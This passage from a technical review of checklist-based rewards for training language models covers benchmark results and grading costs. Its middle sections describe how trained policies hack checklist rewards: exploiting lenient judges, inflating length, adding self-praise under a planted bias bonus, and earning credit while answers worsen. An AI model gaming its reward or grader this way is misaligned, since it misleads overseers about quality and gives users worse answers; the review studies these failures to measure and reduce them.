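HealthBench grades answers against checklists that physicians wrote, so it resembles the training reward. GPQA-Diamond instead uses multiple-choice questions with one correct answer. Gunjal and colleagues found a much smaller relative gain on GPQA-Diamond than on HealthBench, and Liu and colleagues found almost no gain on GPQA-Diamond when they checked carefully.

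The choice of judge had no clear effect on GPQA scores. On half of the questions, the policies trained with different judges averaged between 34.5% and 40.6% over five training runs. When the researchers tested one policy per judge on all 198 questions, shuffling the answer options ten times, the range shrank to between 36.1% and 38.4%. The untrained policy scored 37.0%. The best two-judge method's lead over the single judges was not statistically significant. Alibaba's own post-trained version of the model, Qwen3-4B, scored 39.9% on GPQA-Diamond, slightly more than any of the checklist policies, but 30.8 on HealthBench, less than most of them.

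A policy can learn to ask patients about symptoms, mention risks and recommend urgent care without learning the physics or chemistry that would raise its GPQA score. The weak GPQA result therefore doesn't show that the HealthBench gains are false, but it leaves them with little support from outside checklist grading. Doctors could test the gains by comparing answers from the checklist and direct-rating policies without knowing which was which, but neither research team ran such a test.

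## How models exploit checklist rewards

Policies exploit checklist rewards, as they do reward models, and their measured reward can keep rising after their responses have stopped improving. One argument for checklists was that they would be harder to exploit. For example, Xie, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *From Implicit Weights to Explicit Rubrics*, attribute reward hacking partly to reward models' lack of explicit constraints.

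A flawed response can earn a high checklist reward in two ways. The judge may pass an item that the response doesn't satisfy, such as the moon table's 20-word limit when one explanation has 27 words. Or the response may satisfy every item and still be poor because the checklist left something out. For example, a moon table could meet all three requirements but have fifty rows of trivia that make the right explanation hard to find. A stronger judge makes fewer mistakes on individual items, but it can't make up for an incomplete checklist.

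### When the judge is wrong

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, measured both faults. The team, at Scale AI, used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on about 12,500 medical and 19,800 science questions, with checklists from RubricHub. The reward for a response is

$$R = \frac{\sum_{w_k>0} w_k\, g_k + \sum_{w_k<0} |w_k|\,(1-g_k)}{\sum_k |w_k|}$$

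where $g_k$ is 1 if the judge finds that the response fits the description in item $k$, and 0 otherwise. The weight $w_k$ is positive for something desirable and negative for a fault. With weights of 10, 5 and −5, a response that satisfies the first item, misses the second and avoids the fault earns (10 + 0 + 5)/20, or 0.75. The checklists in the main experiments had only positive weights, so items about faults required their absence.

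The researchers trained one policy per subject with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and another with the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B. Three stronger models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) then graded the responses but took no part in training. To detect false gains, the researchers looked at the items that the training judge had started to pass since the previous check, 25 steps earlier. The exploitation rate is the weighted share of these items that all three reference judges reject:

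$$E = \frac{\sum_k w_k N_k J_k}{\sum_k w_k N_k}$$

Here $N_k$ is 1 if the training judge newly passes the item, $J_k$ is 1 if all three reference judges reject it, and the sums run over all test questions.

| | GPT-4o-mini as judge | GPT-OSS-120B as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong passes before training, medical | 10.3% of verdicts | 4.8% |
| Wrong passes before training, science | 19.8% | 5.5% |
| Exploitation rate, medical | 39%, rising to 65% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
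| Exploitation rate, science | 63%, rising to 75% | 19–28%, no upward trend |
| HealthBench, peak and final score (21.4 before training) | 29.3, then 27.7 | 31.9, then 31.6 |

With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the training reward kept rising almost to the end. In medicine, the reference judges' score rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250, then fell to 0.36 by step 450. On HealthBench, the policy lost 19% of its gain after the peak, calculated from the paper's scores (the paper reports a quarter). By checklist standards the later training was mostly wasted, but the policy still finished well above its starting point on both measures.

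A judge's error rate before training can greatly understate how much false credit it will give during training. GPT-4o-mini wrongly passed items in 10.3% of its medical verdicts on the untrained policy's responses, but by the end of training, 65% of the new credit was false. The judge stayed fixed, unlike in always-yes collapse, so the change came from the policy's responses. The exploitation rate also rose by about 25 points during training for policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters, so the problem isn't limited to small ones.

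Two judges are too few to show exactly how exploitation depends on the rate of wrong passes. Some new credit also comes from inconsistent verdicts rather than anything the policy learned, so the rise in the exploitation rate is better evidence than its level. The reference judges also make mistakes, and some of the credit they rejected in GPT-OSS-120B's runs may have been deserved. On a separate set of responses graded by experts, GPT-OSS-120B agreed with the experts about as well as the reference judges did.

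Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, found a similar split with Qwen3-8B as the policy and GPT-4o-mini as the judge. They had a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, grade the policy every 20 steps. On difficult HealthBench questions, the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while GPT-4o-mini's score climbed to 72%. The gap between the two scores grew from 29 to 44 points. On science questions, the stronger judge's score fell by 21.5 points from its peak. Every science response late in training reached the length limit, so unfinished answers may explain part of that fall.

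Mahmoud's team also found a warning sign that doesn't require an outside judge. They sampled responses from the policy with the checklist in its prompt, then measured the probability the policy assigned to the same responses without the checklist. This probability should rise as the policy learns to meet the requirements unprompted. In all four main runs, it peaked within 100 steps of the peak in the reference judges' score, so a developer could use it to decide when to stop training.

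### The items that judges wrongly pass

The researchers collected 53,447 cases of false credit and used language models to sort them by the type of mistake the judge made. The shares below come from the study, except for two calculated by subtraction. The example items resemble those in the study, and the example responses are invented.

| Mistake | Share of cases | Item | Response that wrongly passes |
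|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts one part of a compound requirement | 32.9% | Says that plasma increases more than red cells in pregnancy, diluting the blood | Mentions the increase but not the dilution |
| Checks only the topic | 21.1% | Same | Says that pregnancy affects the blood |
| Infers a claim that isn't there | 17.9% | Same | Says that mild anemia is common in pregnancy |
| Overlooks a missing reason or qualification | 16.6% | Recommends a blood test and explains why | Only recommends the test |
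| Accepts a related idea | 8.3% | Recommends a test for iron deficiency | Recommends a test for vitamin B12 deficiency |
| Accepts too few examples | 3.1% | Lists at least three symptoms | Lists two |

GPT-4o-mini gave false credit about seven times as often as GPT-OSS-120B, but the mix of mistakes was nearly the same. The most common mistakes involved checklist items that combined several requirements. Splitting these items would probably help even a weak judge, though Mahmoud's team didn't test this.

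Judges can also reward features that no checklist item mentions. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, planted such biases in the reward. They trained Qwen3-4B with a normal checklist score plus a bonus of 0.5 whenever a response contained a chosen feature: certain words, a blessing, self-praise or a particular format. They tested each feature on instruction following and on medical questions, and the policy exploited the planted bias in six of the eight runs.

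The policy began exploiting blessings in medical answers around step 68, but it took more than 450 steps to begin exploiting self-praise in both settings. It exploited features sooner if they tended to appear in good responses early in training, probably because training reinforced both together. Self-praise eventually did the most damage. The policy trained with a self-praise bonus scored 36.1 on HealthBench, compared with 47.4 for a policy trained without a bonus and 42.8 before training. But on Arena-Hard, the self-praising policy from the instruction-following runs scored slightly higher than the one trained without a bonus. An independent AI judge can therefore miss hacking if it has a similar bias.

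### When the checklist leaves something out

Even with GPT-OSS-120B as the training judge, checklist training led to medical answers that other judges considered worse when they weren't given the checklist. Mahmoud's team had the three reference models compare responses from before and after training. The models preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of questions when they had the checklist, but preferred the untrained policy on 78.4% when they didn't.

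The judges also rated the responses from 1 to 7 without the checklist:

| Quality | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The checklists mostly rewarded responses for what they included. Items that required a fact, a disclaimer or a style feature carried 90.2% of the weight, while items that penalized errors or unwanted content carried 8.6%. During training, the average response grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. The policy satisfied 60.4% of the items on safety disclaimers, up from 25.6%, but fewer of the items that ruled something out than before. Longer responses made more claims and therefore more false ones, although responses with higher checklist scores didn't have a higher share of false claims.

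RLCF's universal requirement and RIFL's two extra items are meant to cover such omissions. They can catch faults that developers foresee, but nobody can list every way an answer might mislead readers or waste their time.

A stronger judge limited the damage. In a comparison graded by GPT-5.4 alone, the overall rating in medicine fell by 0.95 points after training with GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, compared with 2.26 with GPT-4o-mini. In science, it fell by 0.31 and 1.65 points, respectively. The remaining losses suggest that better grading isn't enough when the checklist is incomplete.

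The size of these losses depends partly on the judges' instructions, which were to count false claims and to prefer a short, accurate response to a long one with several errors. No humans compared the answers. On HealthBench questions, where items about faults carry more weight, the overall rating fell by only 0.24 points.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* reports that checklist training raised a 4-billion-parameter policy's score on question-specific HealthBench items from 26.6 to 32.1, while its score on separate physician-written criteria fell from 54.1 to 26.0. When asked about a baby with a fever, the trained policy wrote almost 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria, one of which required that the referral not be buried in text.

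The researchers also edited the untrained policy's answers to 300 medical cases and measured how the checklist reward changed. Naming a concrete item without analyzing it added 7.3 points. Deleting the most important recommendation lowered the reward by only 0.9 points, and even rewording an answer without changing its meaning moved it by about one point. Adding up item scores weakens the penalty for omissions, because a policy can make up for leaving out one crucial piece of advice by earning several easy points.

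The harm varies by subject. In the same study, two judges without checklists preferred the untrained policy in medicine, almost always preferred the trained one in writing, and disagreed sharply in science. The medical results therefore shouldn't be taken as typical of all checklist training.

### False credit between dependent items

A checklist reward can also be wrong even when the checklist includes every necessary item and the judge grades each one correctly. *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (Lv, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem, which arises when one item makes sense only if another is satisfied.

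In one example, a patient's potassium level is 3.9 mmol/L, which is normal. The first checklist item requires the response to explain that the level is normal, and the second requires it to conclude that low potassium probably isn't the main cause of the symptoms. A response might call the level dangerously low but blame the symptoms on something else. The judge would correctly fail it on the first item and pass it on the second. Simply adding the item scores gives the response full credit for the second item, even though it has no sound basis for that conclusion.

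The proposed solution, GEAR, reduces the credit for an item when its prerequisites fail. Before training, a language model marks the links between items. If $p_i$ is the judge's score for item $i$, from 0 to 1, the adjusted score is

$$q_i = p_i \prod_{j \in \text{Pa}(i)} \big[q_j + (1-q_j)\,\lambda_{ji}\big]$$

where $\text{Pa}(i)$ is the set of items that item $i$ depends on. The factor $\lambda_{ji}$ is the share of credit that remains if item $j$ fails completely. It is 0.6 for a weak prerequisite and 0.2 for a strong one. It is 0 for an item that applies only under some condition, such as a penalty for recommending a drug that is unsafe in pregnancy. An item without prerequisites keeps its original score.

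In the potassium example, suppose the judge gives the two items 0.1 and 0.9. The link is a strong prerequisite, so the second score becomes 0.9 × (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2), or 0.25. With equal weights, the reward falls from 0.50 to 0.18.

Lv and colleagues compared GEAR with an ordinary sum and with strict gating, which removes all credit for an item if its prerequisite fails. The scores below are averages over medical, writing and legal benchmarks, with three training runs per method.

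| Method | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Valid dependent credit kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sum | 66.4 | 66.6 | 100% |
| Strict gating | 64.0 | 64.1 | 19% |
| GEAR | **72.6** | **73.9** | 27% |

GEAR's gains of 6 to 7 points are much larger than the variation between runs, which was about half a point. Strict gating did worse than an ordinary sum, probably because one mistaken verdict can remove credit for several good items. Links placed at random also lowered the score slightly, so GEAR's gain doesn't come just from discounting some items.

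GEAR removed 96.5% of the false credit, according to the researchers' automatic measure. A single failed strong prerequisite still leaves at least 20% of an item's credit, so a cut this large requires most of the false credit to have involved conditional items or several failed prerequisites. GEAR also removed much of the valid credit. It did better on 300 cases labeled by people, cutting false credit by 88% and keeping 65% of the valid credit.

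A simpler fix achieved more than half of GEAR's gain. Writing each prerequisite into the dependent item and using an ordinary sum raised the average score across both policies from 66.5 to 70.2, compared with 73.3 for GEAR. In a blind comparison, people preferred GEAR's responses in 73% of the pairs that weren't ties, but they judged how well the responses fitted the checklist, not whether the medical or legal content was correct.

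### Comparison with reward models

Yang and colleagues compare their results with a 2023 study by Gao, Schulman and Hilton, which found that true quality also rose and then fell as training continued with reward models. *RubricArmor* (2026) describes one remedy, which is to combine several reward models so that a policy can't rely on the errors of one.

Yang's team tried a version of this idea for checklists that needs less compute. At each training step, they ignored a random 30% or 50% of the items, the same ones for every response to a question. With 50% left out, the stronger judge's average score late in training was 30.1 instead of 28.2 in medicine and 57.4 instead of 50.4 in science. The peak scores changed much less, so the method mainly slowed the decline. The method also can't reward a quality that isn't on the full checklist.

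Both kinds of reward can favor long answers, for partly different reasons. A reward model can learn from human choices to associate length with quality. With a checklist, a longer response has more chances to satisfy an item, and AI judges also tend to prefer length, according to *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025). In *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, ordinary checklist training increased typical response length by 134% for a 2-billion-parameter Qwen model but only 18% for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The co-scientist project let its policy reason at any length but penalized final answers over a strict limit. But in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, cutting responses by 42% didn't improve the score on the physicians' criteria.

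None of these hacking studies trained the same policy against a reward model for comparison. The closest evidence is from the original RLCF experiment, where the Skywork policy seemed to learn to add unrequested material. RLCF apparently had the same effect to a lesser degree. On IFEval, 25 of the RLCF policy's responses passed only under the loose version, compared with 42 of the Skywork policy's.

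That experiment tested only finished policies, and a policy trained with DPO on stored responses doesn't keep generating new responses that could exploit the scorer's weaknesses, as one trained with GRPO does. The results therefore don't show which kind of reward would be harder to exploit over a long training run. A fair test would use GRPO to train copies of the same policy, one against each kind of reward, and have people or independent judges grade both throughout training.

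## What item-by-item grading costs, and what cheaper grading loses

A checklist judge makes many more judgments than a reward model because it grades every item of every response, sometimes several times. The number of judgments is

$$J = N \times G \times K \times S$$

where $N$ is the number of instructions, $G$ the number of responses to each, $K$ the average number of items on a checklist, and $S$ the number of times the judge scores each item. A reward model reads each response once, so it needs only $N \times G$ passes.

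RLCF graded two responses to each of 130,000 instructions, averaging 25 scores for each checklist item. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* shows sample checklists with two to five items. If the average were five, the judge would have produced 32.5 million scores. That is 125 times the 260,000 passes a reward model needs, one per response. The single-score judge in the same experiment also averaged 25 scores per response, for a total of 6.5 million.

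Each reading by the judge also takes more compute. The judge is 2.7 times the size of Skywork and nine times the size of ArmoRM, and its prompt adds more than a page of grading instructions to the user's request and the response.

### Four days of grading for three hours of training

Viswanathan and colleagues timed grading on eight H100 GPUs, varying the number of scores per item. The second column of the table is again based on an assumed five items per checklist.

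| Scores per item | Total scores | Hours of grading | Scores per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.9 million | 32 | 34 |
| 5 | 6.5 million | 40 | 45 |
| 10 | 13 million | 72 | 50 |
| 25 | 32.5 million | 92 | 98 |

Training the policy on the resulting pairs took about three hours on a similar machine. The researchers call the computing time needed for full grading infeasible for many practitioners. The filter discards 60% of the pairs after the judge has graded them, so more than half of that time went to pairs that were not used for training.

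Going from three scores to 25, about an eightfold increase, less than tripled the time, probably because all the scores for an item share one reading of the prompt. A language model first processes its whole prompt and stores the intermediate results, then writes its answer one token at a time. The RLCF team requested all the scores for an item in a single call, so the server could read the prompt once and write 25 short answers from it. Each answer is just a number, so reading the prompt probably takes most of the computation. In *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, a yes/no verdict on a medical answer used an average of 1,137 input tokens and six output tokens.

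Shared reading can't fully explain the timings, since going from five scores to ten added 32 hours, while going from ten to 25 added only 20. The server's load or settings may have differed between runs.

Grading took 57% less time with five scores per item instead of 25. The trained policies did about equally well on IFEval and InFoBench regardless of the number of scores per item. The main drawback was the drop on FollowBench's content and situation constraints described earlier. The researchers suggest that a noisy score is good enough for most requirements but not for difficult or ambiguous ones.

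RLCF's filter may make this worse, because it selects pairs by their largest gap on any item. Suppose single scores have a standard deviation of 15 points and two responses are equally good on all five items. Their largest measured gap will typically be about 6 points with 25 scores per item and about 14 with five. More pairs will then enter the training set because of noise.

Grading with less compute loses part of RLCF's gain on FollowBench, where RLCF had its clearest lead over reward models. It keeps the gain on InFoBench, but ArmoRM came within 0.6 points of RLCF there using one pass per response.

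### Grading during live training

RLCF's judge grades the stored responses once, but GRPO needs new grades at every training step. Letting the policy grade itself would remove the need for a separate judge model, but Cohere's experiment showed that such a policy easily learns to approve everything.

In *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, each training step on medical questions had 32 questions with eight responses each and needed about 7,700 judge requests, which works out to roughly 30 items per question. With ordinary GRPO, judging took 1,451 of the 2,274 seconds in a typical step, about three times as long as generating the responses.

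A small run can still be cheap. For the AdvancedIF demonstration in *Autorubric*, Rao and Callison-Burch paid about $12 for 50 steps of judging by Gemini 3 Flash. Each step had 32 prompts, eight responses per prompt and an average of 7.44 items, with one call per item:

$$32 \times 8 \times 7.44 \times 50 \approx 95{,}000 \text{ calls}$$

That works out to about $0.00013 per verdict. At the same price, RLCF's 32.5 million scores would cost about $4,100, although the real price depends on the judge and the length of the prompts.

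The $12 bought a small and uncertain improvement. On 81 validation prompts, the average checklist score rose from 0.756 to 0.795 at step 25, which the researchers picked as the best of ten checkpoints on those same prompts. When they generated new responses and graded them with GPT-5.4-mini, the gain shrank from 0.039 to 0.023 and was no longer statistically significant. About half the money went to steps after that checkpoint, and by step 45 the score had fallen to 0.629, well below where it started.

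### One item per call, or the whole checklist at once

The simplest way to reduce judge calls is to ask about all the items in one call. *MatrixReward* tests this with Qwen3-8B as the policy, 2,560 general instructions and a 35-billion-parameter Qwen3.6 model as the judge. The judge compares responses in pairs, and each group of eight responses has 28 pairs. With about four items per checklist, grading each item separately takes 112 calls per group.

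The verdicts give each response a win rate on each item:

$$M_{ik} = \frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j \neq i} z_{ijk}$$

Here $z_{ijk}$ is 1 if response $i$ beats response $j$ on item $k$, 0 if it loses and ½ if they tie. After weighting the items as described earlier, the method calculates the reward, apart from a bonus for correct formatting, as

$$r_i = \frac{D_i^-}{D_i^+ + D_i^-}$$

where $D_i^+$ is the distance between the response's weighted results and the best result in the group on every item, and $D_i^-$ is the distance from the worst. In a group of eight love poems, the strongest got 0.95 and the weakest 0.07.

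The next table compares this method with three others and with a version that grades all the items in one call per pair. The last column averages results on AlpacaEval, Arena-Hard, WildBench and a writing benchmark.

| Method | What the judge returns in one call | Calls per group | Judge tokens, billions | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MatrixReward, separate items | Better of two responses on one item | 112 | 2.00 | 63.0 |
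| MatrixReward, all items together | Better of two responses on each item | 28 | 0.52 | 62.2 |
| RRC-SCR | Better of two responses overall, given the checklist | 28 | 0.58 | 61.8 |
| SAW | Item scores for one response | 8 | 0.07 | 57.4 |
| DAPO | One overall score for one response | 8 | 0.07 | 56.1 |

Grading all the items together used 74% fewer tokens and lost 0.8 points, or 1.5 points with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as the policy. Gunjal and colleagues' strongest method also had the judge read the whole checklist at once, so a separate call for each item doesn't seem essential to good results.

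The much larger gap between the top three rows and the bottom two comes mostly from comparing responses in pairs. When the researchers kept MatrixReward's formulas but had the judge score each response separately, the average fell to 57.9. RRC-SCR reached 61.8 with pairwise comparisons and no item verdicts. The methods also differ in other ways. SAW adjusts the item weights during training, and DAPO changes the training algorithm as well as the reward.

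How a method combines verdicts can matter more than how many it collects. Replacing MatrixReward's distance formula with a weighted average of the win rates lowered the score from 63.0 to 59.8, with the same judging work. RRC-SCR scored above 59.8 with a quarter as many calls.

The extra judging also helped much more on some benchmarks than on others. MatrixReward used about 30 times as many judge tokens as DAPO and led by 17.1 points on AlpacaEval and 7.8 on Arena-Hard, but by only 2.0 on the writing benchmark and 0.8 on WildBench. AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard compare pairs of answers, and the same Qwen3.6 model judged both the training and the tests. Part of the lead may therefore come from learning to win that judge's comparisons.

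Pairwise grading also requires many more calls as groups grow. With 16 responses instead of eight, the number of pairs rises from 28 to 120, so four items would need 480 separate calls, compared with 16 for scoring each response once.

### Choosing which items to grade

Another way to reduce grading is to skip some items. The best items to skip are the many that get the same verdict for every response in a group, since they don't affect an ordinary GRPO update. But it is hard to identify these items before grading them.

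The item response model from *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, which the paper calls Rubric Response Theory (RRT), can predict how informative each item will be. A small network reads the prompt and the item, then estimates the item's difficulty $b_j$ and its discrimination $a_j$, which is how sharply the item separates good responses from bad ones. If response $i$ has quality $z_i$, its chance of passing item $j$ is

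$$P_{ij} = \Phi(u_{ij}), \qquad u_{ij} = a_j(z_i - b_j)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. The information that a verdict is expected to give about quality is

$$I_j(z_i) = a_j^2\,\frac{\phi(u_{ij})^2}{P_{ij}(1-P_{ij})}$$

where $\phi$ is the normal bell curve. For an item with $a_j = 1$, the information is 0.64 when the response has an even chance of passing and 0.13 when the chance is 98%. For the earlier question about what to cook for three friends, "Suggests a dish" would score low because almost every response passes. "Dish has no meat or fish" would probably score much higher.

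RRT starts with an estimate of average quality for all eight responses and picks the item with the most total information. The judge grades every response on that item, RRT updates its quality estimates, and the process repeats until the budget runs out.

The researchers tested this with Qwen3.5-4B as the policy, keeping the small network fixed during training. The scores below are averages over four datasets.

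| Reward used in training | Items graded | Share of checklist points earned |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | All | 73.8 |
| Weighted sum | Random half | 71.4 |
| RRT | All | 75.2 |
| RRT | 80%, chosen by information | 74.9 |
| RRT | Half, chosen by information | 73.9 |
| RRT | Random half | 73.2 |

With half the items graded, RRT scored within 0.1 points of ordinary GRPO with full grading. But it scored 1.3 points lower than RRT with full grading, losing almost all of its advantage over the weighted sum. Grading 80% of the items kept most of that advantage. Choosing items by information scored 0.7 points higher than choosing them at random, a small difference given that each method had one training run.

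Halving the items cut judge requests by 49% but shortened the whole training step by only 24% on medical questions and 29% on science questions, because generating responses and updating the policy took as long as before. Setting up RRT also took between 0.9 and 7.6 GPU-hours per dataset to fit the network, not counting the judge calls that produced its training examples.

### How many times to ask

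*RAR²* (Yin, Huang and colleagues, 2026) examines the last term in the cost formula, the number of verdicts per item. The researchers trained Qwen3 models with about 4 and 30 billion parameters, using GPT-OSS-120B as the judge. On more than 40% of HealthBench items, the judge often changed its verdict when it graded the same response again.

If $\varphi$ is the correlation between two verdicts on the same response, the reliability of an average of $S$ verdicts is

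$$\rho_S = \frac{S\varphi}{1 + (S-1)\varphi}$$

Reliability is the share of the variation in average verdicts that comes from real differences between responses. If verdicts on the same response have a correlation of 0.5, reliability is 0.50 for one verdict, 0.83 for five and 0.88 for seven. The cost grows in proportion to the number of verdicts, but each extra verdict raises reliability less than the one before.

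The training results followed this pattern, and gains stopped at about five verdicts. Going from five to seven took 40% more judge calls, changed the scores by at most 0.54%, and lowered them in three of four settings.

RAR² also uses the repeated verdicts to drop items whose differences between responses are probably noise. On HealthBench, the smaller policy scored 49.7 with this filter and 46.2 without it, with both versions averaging five verdicts per item. Dropping a similar share of items at random lowered the score to 43.1. The filter doesn't reduce the amount of grading, because the judge has to grade an item several times to show whether it is unstable.

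The researchers report that RAR² adds less than 3% to training time, but the baseline already averages repeated verdicts. Running judge calls in parallel saves time without reducing computation. The judge ran on 16 GPUs, twice as many as were used to train the smaller policy.

Removing the randomness from the judge's answers makes them consistent with less compute, but agreement with human experts was more than 15% lower than with the judge's high-effort reasoning setting.

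RLCF seemed to need more than five scores per item on FollowBench, but its setup was different. Its judge gave scores from 0 to 100 at a high temperature. DPO then used the same ranking of each stored pair throughout training, so if noise reversed a ranking, it stayed wrong. GRPO collects new verdicts at every step, which gives random errors more chance to cancel out.

### No comparison with reward models at equal cost

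None of these experiments compared checklists with a learned reward model on the same computing budget. In RLCF, the reward models scored each response once, while the checklist judge used days of GPU time. *MatrixReward*, *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, *RAR²* and *Autorubric* don't use a conventional reward model as a baseline.

The computation needed to read a token is roughly proportional to a model's size. If RLCF's judge has 2.7 times as many parameters as Skywork and read each response five times, once per item, it used at least 13 times as much computation. With that much computation, Skywork could have scored about 26 responses per instruction instead of two, ignoring the computation needed to generate them. The researchers could then have trained on the highest- and lowest-scoring responses, which might have produced a better policy or amplified Skywork's apparent bias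 toward attractive formatting.

The calculation leaves out the cost of building a reward model, including the cost of the comparisons used to train it. A developer who downloads an existing model avoids that cost, but one who needs a reward model for a new language or specialty may have to pay it.

More grading computation doesn't guarantee a better policy. RLCF's single-score judge was nine times the size of ArmoRM and scored each response 25 times instead of once, but the policy trained with it did worse on most of the benchmarks than the one trained with ArmoRM.

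The tests that come closest to equal token use are in *MatrixReward*, and they compare AI judges with each other. Item verdicts beat overall verdicts by 0.4 points when both methods compared pairs of responses and used 0.5 to 0.6 billion tokens. When both scored responses one at a time and used 0.07 billion tokens, item scores led by 1.3 points. Both times, the methods also turned verdicts into rewards differently, so these small leads may not come from the checklist format.
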